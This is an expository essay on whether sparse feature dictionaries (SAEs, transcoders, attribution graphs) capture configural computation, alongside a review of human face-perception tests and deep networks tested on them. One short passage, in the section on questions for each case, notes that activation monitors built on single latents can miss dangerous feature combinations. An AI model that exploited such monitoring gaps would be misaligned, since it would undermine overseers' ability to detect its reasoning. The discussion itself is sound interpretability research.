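# Can Sparse Feature Dictionaries Capture Configural Computation in Neural Networks?

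## Configural computation and sparse feature dictionaries

Configural computation is computation whose result depends on the combination or arrangement of parts, and so differs from the sum of what each part contributes alone. For example, a picture of a duck standing on a capybara contains the same animals as a picture of a capybara standing on a duck. The pictures differ in which animal is on top, which is a fact about the pair. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use this example to point out that if a network stored the scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, both pictures would produce the same sum, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

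Much recent research on the internal workings of neural networks relies on lists of this kind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds another network's internal activity as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label the vectors ("Golden Gate Bridge", "error in code"), note which ones are active on an input, and trace how they influence one another. If a network stores the difference between the two pictures in a form that such a sum leaves out, the list can look complete but omit that difference. Psychologists met a similar problem with faces and have long used experiments that separate recognition by parts from recognition that depends on arrangement.

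### Activations and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and it helps to picture that list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every token (a word or a piece of a word) has a running vector of this sort, the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from other positions in the text. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small networks that work on each position separately) transform what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the running total after layer ℓ as

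h_ℓ = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), with k running from 1 to ℓ,

where h₀ is the vector for the token itself. The stream is therefore a sum, but the functions that produce its terms are not. An MLP layer passes its input through a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and at that step two features can have a joint effect that neither has alone.

Single numbers in these vectors seldom have one clear meaning. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore look for features, the properties that a network represents, in directions of the space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has a fixed direction and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of those directions:

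x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here φᵢ is the direction of feature i, and αᵢ is its strength on the input in question.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Several findings count against the strong version. Language models represent the days of the week around a circle, and one type of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric layers. The weak version is much harder to refute, and researchers can infer little about one feature from evidence that another is linear.

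A linear hypothesis does not rule out configural computation, because it concerns how a network stores a result and leaves open how the network computed it. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99 per cent. Whose disc it is depends on both the disc's colour and whose turn it is, and neither alone determines it. So the network had combined the two and then stored the result as a direction.

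The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the number that can be nearly perpendicular, with pairwise overlap below any fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with n. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of five features in a plane, represented by arrows that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows overlap by cos 72°, about 0.31, so a feature at full strength makes each neighbour look almost a third active. This works only if few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with several unrelated meanings can arise for other reasons.

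### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of very many, the obvious job is to recover the directions. An SAE attempts this in two steps. Its encoder computes a strength for every latent, a latent being one learned unit of the autoencoder:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The vector eᵢ fixes which direction latent i responds to, and the number cᵢ sets its threshold. The strengths together form the sparse code, in which nearly every entry is zero on any one input. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

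x̂ = d₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the dictionary vector of latent i, and d₀ is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to minimise a loss, averaged over a large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes activity, which pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used these formulas in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to train dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Two later designs change how the code becomes sparse but keep the decoder as a weighted sum. A top-k SAE keeps only the k largest strengths,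 and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate cut-off for each latent.

The worry about configural computation comes from the decoder being linear. The encoder has a threshold, so a latent can in principle respond to a combination. But in the decoder, latent i always adds the same vector dᵢ, scaled by its activation, whatever else is active. A "duck" latent with a fixed activation therefore adds the same vector whether the duck is on top or underneath.

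An SAE describes the state of a network at one point, and researchers who want to follow a computation from layer to layer use a related tool, the transcoder. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for an MLP layer: it takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) sets out how to work backwards from a late latent to the earlier ones that made it active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram for a single prompt, with nodes for the input tokens, the active latents, the candidate outputs and whatever the transcoder failed to rebuild. An arrow from latent s to latent t has the weight

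A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t),

which is the activity of s times the strength of the connection. All the arrows into t add up to its total input, and t is active if the total passes its threshold. To obtain such tidy sums, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns at the values they took on that prompt, so the graph omits why the model attended where it did. They also warn that a transcoder can match the activations of a network without using the same mechanism.

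### Conjunction, relation and template

The word "configural" covers at least three different things, and a dictionary could capture one and miss another.

A conjunction is the presence of both parts. A detector for "duck and capybara" responds to both of the opening pictures but not to either animal alone. Ameisen and colleagues found such detectors in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, where some latents become active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Neither digit alone is enough to activate them, so each of these latents is a conjunction latent, a single latent that stands for a whole combination. They feed other latents that stand for a sum ending in 5.

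A relation depends on how parts are arranged, so the test for a relation detector is to swap the parts' positions. A detector for "the duck is on top" must respond when the duck is above the other animal, but not when the two are swapped. It should also work with new animals, such as a duck on a dog. To represent a relation in this reusable way, a network needs binding, a way to record which animal has which role. Theorists have proposed several binding methods, including one that multiplies each animal's vector by a matrix for its role and then adds the results.

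A template is a single unit tuned to a whole pattern. One template for each picture is enough to tell the two pictures apart. But nobody could extract the duck, the capybara or the relation "on top of" from a template, and a template for a duck on a capybara doesn't work for a duck on a dog.

| Picture | Conjunction: duck and capybara | Relation: duck on top of another animal | Template: duck on capybara |
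|---|---|---|---|
| Neither animal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duck alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capybara alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duck on capybara | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capybara on duck | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Duck on dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The upper four rows are identical for all three detectors, so an experimenter who tried only those pictures would see clear evidence of a joint effect but could not tell which kind it was.

### The interaction contrast

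There is a simple measure of that joint effect. Take the response R to A and B together, to A alone, to B alone and to neither, and compute

I = R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither).

If A adds the same amount to the response with B as without it, this interaction contrast is zero. Two imaginary units show the arithmetic:

| Input | Additive unit | Interacting unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
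| A alone | 3 | 3 |
| B alone | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 6 | 9 |
| Interaction contrast | 6 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 | 9 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 3 |

In the additive unit, A adds 2 to the output with or without B. In the interacting unit, A adds 2 without B and 5 with B, and the contrast is the difference, 5 − 2 = 3. The contrast is negative when the parts are redundant. For example, a unit that outputs 1 for A, B or both, and 0 for neither, has a contrast of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

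The contrast depends on the scale of measurement. Responses of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a contrast of 2, but their logarithms have a contrast of zero because 6 is 2 times 3. An interaction in probabilities may therefore vanish in log-probabilities, so a claim that two features interact means little unless the scale is given. The contrast also does not measure arrangement. All three duck detectors have a contrast of 1 on their upper four rows, and only their responses to the swapped picture and the dog distinguish them.

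### A worked example

Suppose that a network's activation has the form

x = a·u + b·v + ab·w,

where a is 1 if feature A is present and 0 if not, and b does the same for feature B. Let u, v and w be perpendicular directions of length 1. There are four possible activations: zero when both features are absent, u for A alone, v for B alone, and u + v + w for both. The interaction contrast of x is (u + v + w) − u − v + 0 = w, so w is exactly the joint effect. If A is the duck and B the capybara, w marks a conjunction. Both of the opening pictures give u + v + w, and a network that distinguishes them must have some further term that depends on the arrangement.

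A dictionary that contains only u and v reconstructs a·u + b·v and leaves an error of ab·w. This error is zero unless both features are on, when it equals w. If both are on for one input in a hundred, the average squared error is only 0.01, and a researcher who looks at averages will hardly notice it.

Training would spread this error across more inputs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that an optimal dictionary has to absorb a missing direction into an existing latent if that direction appears only when the latent is active. A dictionary with a "dog" latent and no "labrador" latent will mix some labrador into dog. The same applies in the example here, because w appears only when A and B are both present. Suppose the two dictionary vectors shift towards w, becoming u + t·w and v + t·w. The errors are then −t·w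 for A alone, −t·w for B alone, and (1 − 2t)·w for both. If the four cases are equally common, and ignoring the penalty on activity, the total squared error is smallest at t = 1/3, where it falls from 1 to 1/3. Every input containing A or B now has a small error, and the latent labelled "duck" includes some of the "duck with capybara" direction.

The tilt doesn't change the interaction contrast of the errors, which is still w/3 + w/3 + w/3 = w. As long as one latent depends only on A and another only on B, the reconstruction is additive and its contrast is zero. The whole joint effect must therefore be in the error, however training distributes it.

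Adding a third latent with direction w corrects the reconstruction. Its encoder computes ReLU(w · x), which equals ab, and the error disappears in all four cases. A researcher can now find a latent that is active exactly when the duck and the capybara are both present, but the latent doesn't show how the network produced w. An earlier MLP layer may have added the signals for A and B and responded only when the total passed a threshold. A template matching the entire picture may have produced w without using u or v, or the network may have learned a third cue, such as a caption, that accompanied the pair in every example. The four activations would be the same under each explanation, and an SAE trains only on activations. To distinguish the explanations, a researcher has to examine earlier layers, for example by deleting the signal for A there and checking whether w also disappears.

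Training does not favour the dictionary of u, v and w. Dorrell proves that in an optimal dictionary no latent turns on only while another is active, and the latent for w breaks that rule. The reason is the penalty on latent activity. When both features are present, three separate latents incur a penalty of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while a single latent that points along u + v + w incurs √3, about 1.73. The dictionary with the lower penalty has one latent for A without B, one for B without A, and one for the pair. It reconstructs all four activations perfectly, but its "duck" latent is off whenever a capybara is also present. Researchers call such gaps feature absorption, and they call the replacement of a general latent by specific ones feature splitting. Dorrell's result is for an idealised version of the training problem, but it seems to hold in practice. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early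 OpenAI language model, Dorrell tested some 3,700 latents, about 14 million pairings, and found no pair that violated the condition.

The sparsity penalty can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a network only adds, so that x = a·u + b·v, with no w term. When both features are present, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2, while one latent along u + v incurs √2, about 1.41. Given enough latents, training can therefore produce a conjunction latent for two features that the network only added together. Such a latent is weak evidence that the network computed a conjunction. The interaction contrast of x is better evidence, because it equals w in a network that computes the conjunction and zero in one that only adds.

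### Three questions for each case

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that monitoring internal activations has become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Monitoring single latents will miss a dangerous combination that no single latent represents. Editing a model can also fail, because switching off the latent for w leaves u and v in place, and a later layer may combine them again.

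The worked example suggests what to ask of any dictionary.

1. Does the dictionary contain the outcome of the computation? The dictionary of u and v does not, and its error shows as much. A dictionary with any latent for the pair does.

2. Does it show the constituents and their relation? A dictionary with one latent for the pair and separate latents for each animal alone has the outcome, but nothing in the code for the pair says that a duck is involved. The addition latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku show how easily people confuse an outcome with its constituents. Ameisen and colleagues at first took a latent for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5", judging by the text that followed it. They could correct the label because in arithmetic it is possible to try every pair of numbers. Nobody can do that for ducks.

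3. Does a circuit built from the dictionary explain how the outcome was computed? Suppose that an attribution graph has two arrows into the pair latent, one from A and one from B, each with a weight of 1. If the latent's threshold lies between 1 and 2, it needs both inputs. If the threshold lies between 0 and 1, either input will do. On a prompt that contains both animals the arrows are the same in the two cases, and a researcher has to remove A and B one at a time to find out whether the latent computes "and" or "or".

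## The face perception tests and what they establish

Researchers can delete one signal in a neural network and see whether another disappears, but psychologists can seldom do that to a person. Instead, they alter pictures of faces and measure how well people recognise or match them. The four classic alterations are turning a face upside down, rotating the eyes and mouth within it, joining halves of two different faces, and showing a nose or mouth with and without the face around it.

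### Upside-down faces

People find upside-down faces hard to recognise, but they might have the same trouble with anything they usually see one way up. Yin (1969), in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, tested this with photographs of men's faces, photographs of houses, silhouettes of aeroplanes and drawings of a stick figure in motion. Twenty-six volunteers looked at series of 40 pictures, for three seconds each, and then tried to pick the picture they had seen from each of 24 pairs. Every volunteer did this with both upright and inverted pictures. There were 12 pairs of each kind in each orientation, so guessing would produce about six errors per 12 pairs.

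Upright faces were the easiest material, averaging 0.89 errors, and inverted faces were the hardest, averaging 4.35. Inversion increased errors much less for houses (2.23 to 3.42) and stick figures (2.35 to 3.27), and hardly at all for aeroplanes (3.65 to 3.85).

Inversion may cause the most errors in whatever material is easiest upright. To test this, Yin compared drawings of faces with drawings of faceless figures in period costume, which turned out to be even easier than the faces. Inversion added 1.34 errors for the faces (1.35 to 2.69) and only 0.30 for the costumes (0.48 to 0.78). The gap is less impressive in proportional terms, since errors roughly doubled for faces and rose by a factor of 1.6 for costumes. In the first experiment, the effect was largest for faces on either scale.

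Yin concluded that two factors were at work, a general one for familiar objects with a usual orientation and a special one for faces. The experiments could not settle what the special factor was. Volunteers said that they remembered most pictures by some distinguishing detail but often remembered a face by a general impression, and none of them could do this with inverted faces. Wang (2019), in *Investigating the Time Course of Part-Based and Holistic Processing in Face Perception*, credits Yin with the conclusion that inversion disrupts the processing of faces as wholes, but the data don't establish this. The design doesn't separate the processing of parts from the processing of wholes, so the results could be the same if people were just bad at recognising upside-down eyes.

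The special factor may not be specific to faces. Diamond and Carey (1986) found that dog experts showed an inversion effect for the breeds they knew best. Inversion also impairs object recognition, so a larger effect for faces cannot prove that they are processed in a different way. Piepers and Robbins (2012), in *A Review and Clarification of the Terms “holistic,” “configural,” and “relational”*, therefore class the inversion effect as an indirect measure.

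### The Thatcher illusion

The second alteration keeps the face upright and rotates only some of its parts. Thompson (1980) introduced it in *Margaret Thatcher* with a picture of the British prime minister. According to Hachette Learning's *The Thatcher illusion*, Thompson had cut the eyes and mouth out of a poster and meant only to move them, but by chance they ended up rotated by 180 degrees. The resulting face looks grotesque upright but more or less normal when the whole picture is upside down.

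Of the four combinations of upright or inverted parts with an upright or inverted face, only inverted parts in an upright face look bizarre. This is a joint effect in the sense of the interaction contrast, but it need not involve anything elaborate. A unit that added two signals and responded only above a threshold would behave the same way. Martinez-Conde, in *Illusion of the Week*, explains that when the altered face is turned upside down, the eyes and mouth are the right way up, so they look normal even though they don't match the rest of the face. That cannot be the full explanation, because an ordinary photograph held upside down has inverted eyes and an inverted mouth and doesn't look bizarre either.

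The evidence for this illusion is what viewers see, not a test score. McKone, Aimola Davies and colleagues (2013), in *Importance of the Inverted Control in Measuring Holistic Face Processing*, observe that conference audiences of all backgrounds laugh only when the picture turns upright. People who know the trick can often tell that an inverted version has been altered, but it still doesn't look bizarre to them. Johnston, Baker and Stone (2014), in *Thatcher's Britain*, also produced strong versions of the illusion with pictures of things other than faces, provided the pictures had a familiar standard layout and a usual way up.

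### Composite faces

Composite faces measure how much one part of a face affects the judgement of another, which neither inversion nor the Thatcher illusion does. Young, Hellawell and Hay, in *Configurational Information in Face Perception* (1987, reprinted in 2013), joined the top half of one celebrity's face to the bottom half of another's and asked people to name the person in one half. Aligned halves seem to fuse into the face of a stranger. In the control condition, the experimenters slid the halves apart sideways, which kept the same information on the screen but broke up the face.

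In Shyi and Wang's *Testing Differential Holistic Processing Within a Face* (2016), people took an average of 1,297 milliseconds to name a celebrity from the top half of a face when the two halves were aligned, and 1,041 when they were misaligned. The difference, called the composite effect, was 256 milliseconds. For bottom halves, the averages were 1,282 and 1,123, a difference of 159 milliseconds. These differences show that the irrelevant half interfered more when it was in its proper place. A single naming time can't show this interference by itself, because some celebrities are harder to name than others.

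In a second experiment, Young and colleagues turned the composites upside down, and the interference disappeared. Murphy, Gray and Cook (2017) point out in *The Composite Face Illusion* that inversion is a useful second control because it keeps the continuous outline that misalignment breaks. If the outline alone caused the interference, inverted composites would show it too.

Hole, in *Configurational factors in the perception of unfamiliar faces* (1994), also found the effect with strangers' faces by asking people to match halves instead of naming them. In the usual version of this task, people judge whether two composites have the same top half. When the tops are identical but the bottoms differ, people are slower or less accurate if the halves are aligned. Murphy and colleagues review studies in which the bottom half also affects how old, attractive or trustworthy the top half looks.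 One study they review tested 12 people who had been deprived of vision by cataracts in their first months of life. They showed little or no composite effect, and they did better than people with normal sight when the faces were aligned.

Carey and Diamond (1994) took the composite effect to show that people encode relations among facial parts and that this encoding is sensitive to orientation. But changing the bottom half of a face changes the shape of the mouth as well as its distance from the eyes, so the test cannot show whether relations are responsible for the effect.

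### Parts and wholes

The rest of the face is a hindrance in the composite test, but it could help in the test that Tanaka and Farah (1993) designed for *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*. They built six male faces by computer from three pairs of eyes, three noses and three mouths, all set in the same outline. Each part appeared in two of the six faces, so no single part identified anyone. Twenty students learned the names of the faces and then answered two types of question. In one, they saw two noses and had to say which was Larry's. In the other, they saw two complete faces that differed only in the nose and had to say which was Larry. The complete faces therefore added no information that could help them choose.

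The students also learned a set of scrambled faces, such as one with the nose below and to the left of the mouth. Two further experiments, with 20 students each, used inverted faces and houses. For houses, the parts were doors and windows. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would yield 50.

| Experiment | Material | Part alone | Part in the whole | Gain from the whole |
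|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal faces | 62 | 73 | +11 |
| 1 | Scrambled faces | 71 | 64 | −7 |
| 2 | Upright faces | 65 | 74 | +9 |
| 2 | Inverted faces | 64 | 65 | +1 |
| 3 | Faces | 65 | 77 | +12 |
| 3 | Houses | 81 | 79 | −2 |

As in the composite test, the differences matter more than the individual percentages. Students recognised the parts of houses better than the parts of faces, but this may only mean that the doors and windows were easier to tell apart. The relevant measure is how much better students recognised a part when they saw it in the whole. This gain was larger for normal faces than for the comparison material by 18 percentage points in the first experiment, 8 in the second and 14 in the third.

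Tanaka and Farah inferred that people recognise faces more holistically than other things. They called a representation holistic if it has no internal part structure, and argued that a part with its own representation should be relatively easy to recognise alone. They claimed only that face recognition relies more on wholes, not that faces have no part representations at all.

In the first experiment, students were reliably better at recognising whole normal faces than whole scrambled ones, but they were not reliably worse at recognising isolated parts of normal faces than isolated parts of scrambled ones. This is stronger evidence that seeing the whole face helps than that people don't represent its parts separately.

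### First-order, second-order and holistic

Researchers have never agreed on terms for describing these results. Diamond and Carey draw the clearest distinction, between first-order and second-order relations. First-order relations are the layout that all faces share, with the eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth. They help people detect that something is a face. Second-order relations are the differences in spacing from one face to the next, such as how far apart the eyes are, and on many accounts they help people tell faces apart. Tanaka and Farah's scrambled faces violate the first-order relations, whereas moving the eyes slightly closer together changes only a second-order relation.

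"Holistic" is harder to define. On the strictest reading, which Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) call the extreme version, people do not decompose faces into parts at all. They represent a face as a template, in the sense of the duck and capybara example. Piepers and Robbins object that a person's face changes with viewpoint, expression and hairstyle, so this account would require a huge number of templates for each acquaintance. They favour a weaker reading, in which people integrate information from across the face and also process the parts separately. Supporters of this reading disagree about whether the integrated representation contains only the spacing between parts or also their shapes.

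"Configural" overlaps with both. Piepers and Robbins use it interchangeably with "relational", and treat it as equivalent to "holistic" only when people integrate all the spacing information in a face. Lewis and Hills (2018), in *Perceived Race Affects Configural Processing but Not Holistic Processing*, instead classify holistic processing as one of three types of configural processing, alongside sensitivity to first-order and to second-order relations. Tanaka and Farah thought that the two concepts might be identical. Two papers that report "configural processing" may well have measured different things.

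### Why researchers need the inverted control

A composite effect can arise even when a person does not fuse the two halves of a face. Suppose someone is asked to judge the top half but cannot narrow their attention to it. The bottom half interferes when the halves are aligned, because it falls within the attended area, and interferes less when they are misaligned, because part of it falls outside. This difference in interference would appear in the scores as a composite effect.

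McKone and colleagues argue that this is why every study should include inverted faces. The pictures, instructions and responses are the same in both orientations, so wide attention should interfere about equally in both. If the composite effect appears only for upright faces, wide attention cannot be the cause. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the average effect for inverted faces was close to zero. In their own five experiments, however, inverted faces sometimes produced large composite effects, depending in a complicated way on the participants and the pictures. Only judgements of the top half gave valid scores.

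The part-whole test has a similar weakness. People remember things better when the test resembles what they studied, and in this test they study whole faces, so whole faces could have an advantage without any holistic processing. Tanaka and Farah's second experiment provides good evidence against this explanation, but only for that experiment. The students also studied inverted faces as wholes, yet the whole-face advantage for those was only one point. McKone and colleagues found a part-whole effect for inverted faces in a sixth experiment, and they advise treating an upright score as a pure measure of holistic processing only if the same design gives no effect for inverted faces.

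Their advice assumes that people never process inverted faces holistically. Some researchers think they do, but more weakly, in which case an inverted effect could be genuine. McKone and colleagues answer that nobody reports seeing the illusions in inverted faces, however long they look. This is good evidence about what people see, though it doesn't prove that every inverted effect in accuracy or reaction time is an artefact.

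### Two versions of the composite test

Researchers disagree about the matching form of the composite test for a different reason. The standard design uses two of the four possible types of trial.

| Top halves | Bottom halves | Correct answer | Standard design | Complete design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | "Same" | Scored | Scored |
| Different | Different | "Different" | Shown, not scored | Scored |
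| Same | Same | "Same" | Absent | Scored |
| Different | Same | "Different" | Absent | Scored |

In the standard design, the composite effect is the loss of accuracy or speed on the first type of trial when the halves are aligned. The correct answer on these trials is always "same", so if alignment makes people more inclined to answer "different", their accuracy will fall just as it would if the halves had fused. Murphy and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers changed people's beliefs about the task to shift this bias. This changed the standard score but not the complete score.

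The complete design compares trials on which the correct answer is the same for both halves (congruent trials) with trials on which it differs (incongruent trials). It measures performance by d′, a statistic that separates the ability to tell faces apart from the readiness to say "same". In an experiment with 16 students, Shyi and Wang found that d′ was 1.21 higher on congruent trials than on incongruent ones when the halves were aligned, and 0.27 higher when they were misaligned.

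Critics of the complete design reply that the irrelevant half may simply bias people's answers. If the bottom halves are the same, people may be inclined to say "same", and this can happen with any object. The design has produced composite effects for unfamiliar Chinese characters. Piepers and Robbins note that when congruency effects are scored without comparing them across alignment, even misaligned novel objects appear to be "holistically" processed. Trials on which both halves differ are also a problem, because fusion could make the top halves look either more or less alike, depending on how similar the bottom halves are.

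Lewis and Hills scored one experiment under both designs and found an effect each time. But according to Murphy and colleagues, the two scores don't correlate across individuals, so a person who shows a large effect under one design won't necessarily show a large effect under the other.

### Do the tests measure the same thing?

If the inversion, part-whole and composite effects all came from one holistic process, people who show a strong effect on one test should tend to show strong effects on the others. And if that process is what makes people good with faces, stronger effects should predict better face recognition.

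Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026), in *Task-specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, gave all three tests to 202 young adults, 102 White British and 100 Malaysian Chinese, using faces of each group's own ethnicity. They measured face memory with the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which people learn six faces and then pick them out from among strangers. All three effects were clear in the average scores: 79 per cent correct for upright faces against 54 for inverted ones, 78 for wholes against 68 for parts, and 81 for misaligned composites against 74 for aligned ones.

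| | Face memory | Inversion | Part-whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 0.385 | | |
| Part-whole | 0.307 | 0.193 | |
| Composite | 0.077 | 0.012 | −0.117 |

Inversion and part-whole effects modestly predicted face memory, even after Leong and colleagues adjusted for memory of cars. The standard version of the composite effect did not predict face memory.

These tests were noisy, which can hide a real correlation. The inversion score had a reliability of 0.56 in the British group and 0.67 in the Malaysian group, and the composite score had reliabilities of 0.44 and 0.66. The highest correlation one can expect between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If inversion and composite scores reflected exactly the same ability, they should have correlated at about 0.50 in the British group and 0.67 in the Malaysian group. A correlation of 0.012 is too low for noise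 alone to explain.

The process behind the composite effect may still be useful despite these results. Nearly all adults may have as much of it as they need, so that having more makes no difference. Leong and colleagues also suggest a methodological explanation. The memory, inversion and part-whole tests always include the right face among the options, whereas the composite test includes trials with no match, so the correlations may partly reflect skill at one type of question.

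Earlier findings on how holistic processing relates to face recognition ability are just as mixed. *Do congenital prosopagnosia and the other-race effect affect the same face recognition mechanisms?* cites one study in which holistic scores shared 0.3 per cent of their variance with recognition ability and another in which they shared 16 per cent.

The inversion and composite tests also differ in which faces produce an effect. In *The composite effect reveals that human (but not other primate) faces are special*, Sulikowski, Favelle and colleagues (2023) found that inversion impaired people's ability to match chimpanzee, gibbon and marmoset faces about as much as human faces. However, they found convincing evidence of a composite effect only for human faces.

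### The case against spacing

One popular explanation of holistic effects is that people recognise a face by its second-order relations. *Do congenital prosopagnosia and the other-race effect affect the same face recognition mechanisms?* provides some support for this. Sensitivity to changes in spacing shared 24 per cent of its variance with scores on the Cambridge test, while sensitivity to changes in the parts shared only 9 per cent. However, the sample included people with prosopagnosia, a severe difficulty in recognising faces, and such a wide range of ability tends to enlarge correlations.

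Burton, Schweinberger, Jenkins and Kaufmann argued in 2015 that spacing matters very little for recognising familiar faces. One of their reasons is that people still recognise someone they know after large changes to the spacing. For example, if the eyes in a photograph are twice as far apart as the nose and mouth, stretching the photograph to twice its height makes the two distances equal, yet the person is still easy to recognise. Defenders of spacing could reply that people compare vertical distances only with other vertical distances, since stretching preserves those ratios, but they would then have to specify which distances count and why. Burton and colleagues complain that they seldom do, and Murphy and colleagues agree that configural and holistic accounts are under-specified. Lewis and Hills add that people are poor at reproducing the correct proportions of a face.

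The argument concerns familiar faces, but much of the evidence for spacing comes from unfamiliar ones. *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?* describes experiments in which skill at matching unfamiliar faces correlated only weakly with skill at matching familiar ones, so findings about unfamiliar faces may not apply to familiar ones. The composite effect holds even if the argument is right, because it doesn't depend on any theory about distances, and Young and colleagues first found it with the faces of celebrities their volunteers knew well.

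### What could produce the effects

The composite and part-whole tests establish that people do not judge one part of an upright face independently of the rest. Wang lists several mechanisms that could produce this behaviour, including a template of the whole face, a representation of the relations between parts, and a habit of attending to all the parts at once. In the last case, the parts could have separate representations. Wang also describes work by Fitousi, who found a composite effect but not two other signs of holistic processing in the same faces. Irrelevant variation in one half did not slow judgements of the other, and people did not process the two halves together any faster than independent processes would allow.

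McKone and colleagues cite brain recordings that show a trace of the composite illusion only 170 milliseconds after a face appears, which they consider too early for a deliberate decision. This suggests that at least part of the effect is perceptual, but several perceptual mechanisms could produce such an early signal.

One of those mechanisms consists of nothing but addition. Murphy and colleagues describe models based on principal component analysis, a method that finds a few whole-face patterns whose weighted sums come as close as possible to a set of training faces. Suppose that in the training faces happy eyes always come with a happy mouth, and angry eyes with an angry mouth. Score each half +1 if it is happy and −1 if it is angry. A single pattern then covers all the variation, and the model reconstructs the eyes as

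eyes′ = (eyes + mouth) / 2.

If a happy part scores 1, an angry part scores −1, and the perceived expression is their average, then happy eyes above a happy mouth score (1 + 1)/2 = 1, or fully happy. The same eyes above an angry mouth score (1 − 1)/2 = 0, or neutral. The mouth changes how the eyes look, as in a composite face, even though the formula only adds the parts and has an interaction contrast of zero. A template or a code for the relations between parts could also produce this effect. Naming times of 1,297 and 1,041 milliseconds are compatible with all three explanations.

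## Artificial networks given the face tests

Psychologists have to infer the cause of a holistic effect from errors and reaction times. In an artificial network, researchers can read the activity of every unit, and they can repeat the test after retraining the network or changing the size of its units.

### The Thatcher illusion as a distance

A network can't report that a face looks grotesque. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations between brains and deep networks*, therefore restated the Thatcher illusion in terms of distances. If an altered face looks bizarre only when upright, the normal and altered versions should be further apart in the viewer's representation when both are upright than when both are upside down. For each layer of a network, they treated the activations for the two versions as two points and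 computed a Thatcher index:

T = (d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

Here d_upright is the distance between the normal and altered faces when both are upright, and d_inverted is the distance when both are upside down. The index is zero for raw pixels, because turning both pictures upside down doesn't change how much they differ. The index is positive for people.

Jacob and colleagues tested three networks on 20 pairs of faces. All three had much the same architecture, VGG-16 (2014). In the network trained to classify objects, the index was positive in some middle and later layers but slightly negative in the last two. In VGG-Face, which was trained to identify people, the index rose from layer to layer and stayed high to the end. The network with random weights showed no effect. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the illusion, and training on upright faces produces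 much more of it than training on objects.

A network can have a high index without relating one part of the face to another, though. Suppose a unit responds with 1 to upright eyes and 0 to upside-down eyes, wherever they are in the picture. It distinguishes the normal face from the altered one equally well in both orientations, so both distances are 1 and the index is 0. Now suppose the unit responds only to upright eyes in the upper half of the picture. The upright distance is still 1, but turning the pictures upside down puts the eyes in the lower half, so the unit responds to neither version and the distance is 0. The index is then (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1, the highest possible value, even though the unit's response doesn't depend on the nose or mouth. Most portraits have the eyes in the upper half, so training on faces could easily produce such units.

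### Inversion and missing parts

Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether inversion impairs a network's recognition of faces more than its recognition of objects, as it does in people. They retrained only the last layer of VGG-Face to distinguish 30 people and 30 cups, then tested the network on new upright and inverted pictures. Inversion reduced accuracy much more for faces than for cups. VGG-16 trained on objects did not show this effect. AlexNet, an older architecture, showed it after training on faces but not after training on objects, so the training was responsible for the effect.

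VGG-Face mistook 83 per cent of the upside-down faces for cups, whereas the object-trained AlexNet classed 99.7 per cent of them as faces. VGG-Face's activations fitted its errors. In the first of its three final layers, the patterns for upside-down faces correlated at 0.66 with those for cups and at −0.04 with those for upright faces. Tian and colleagues concluded that the network represents upside-down faces as objects, as has also been proposed for people.

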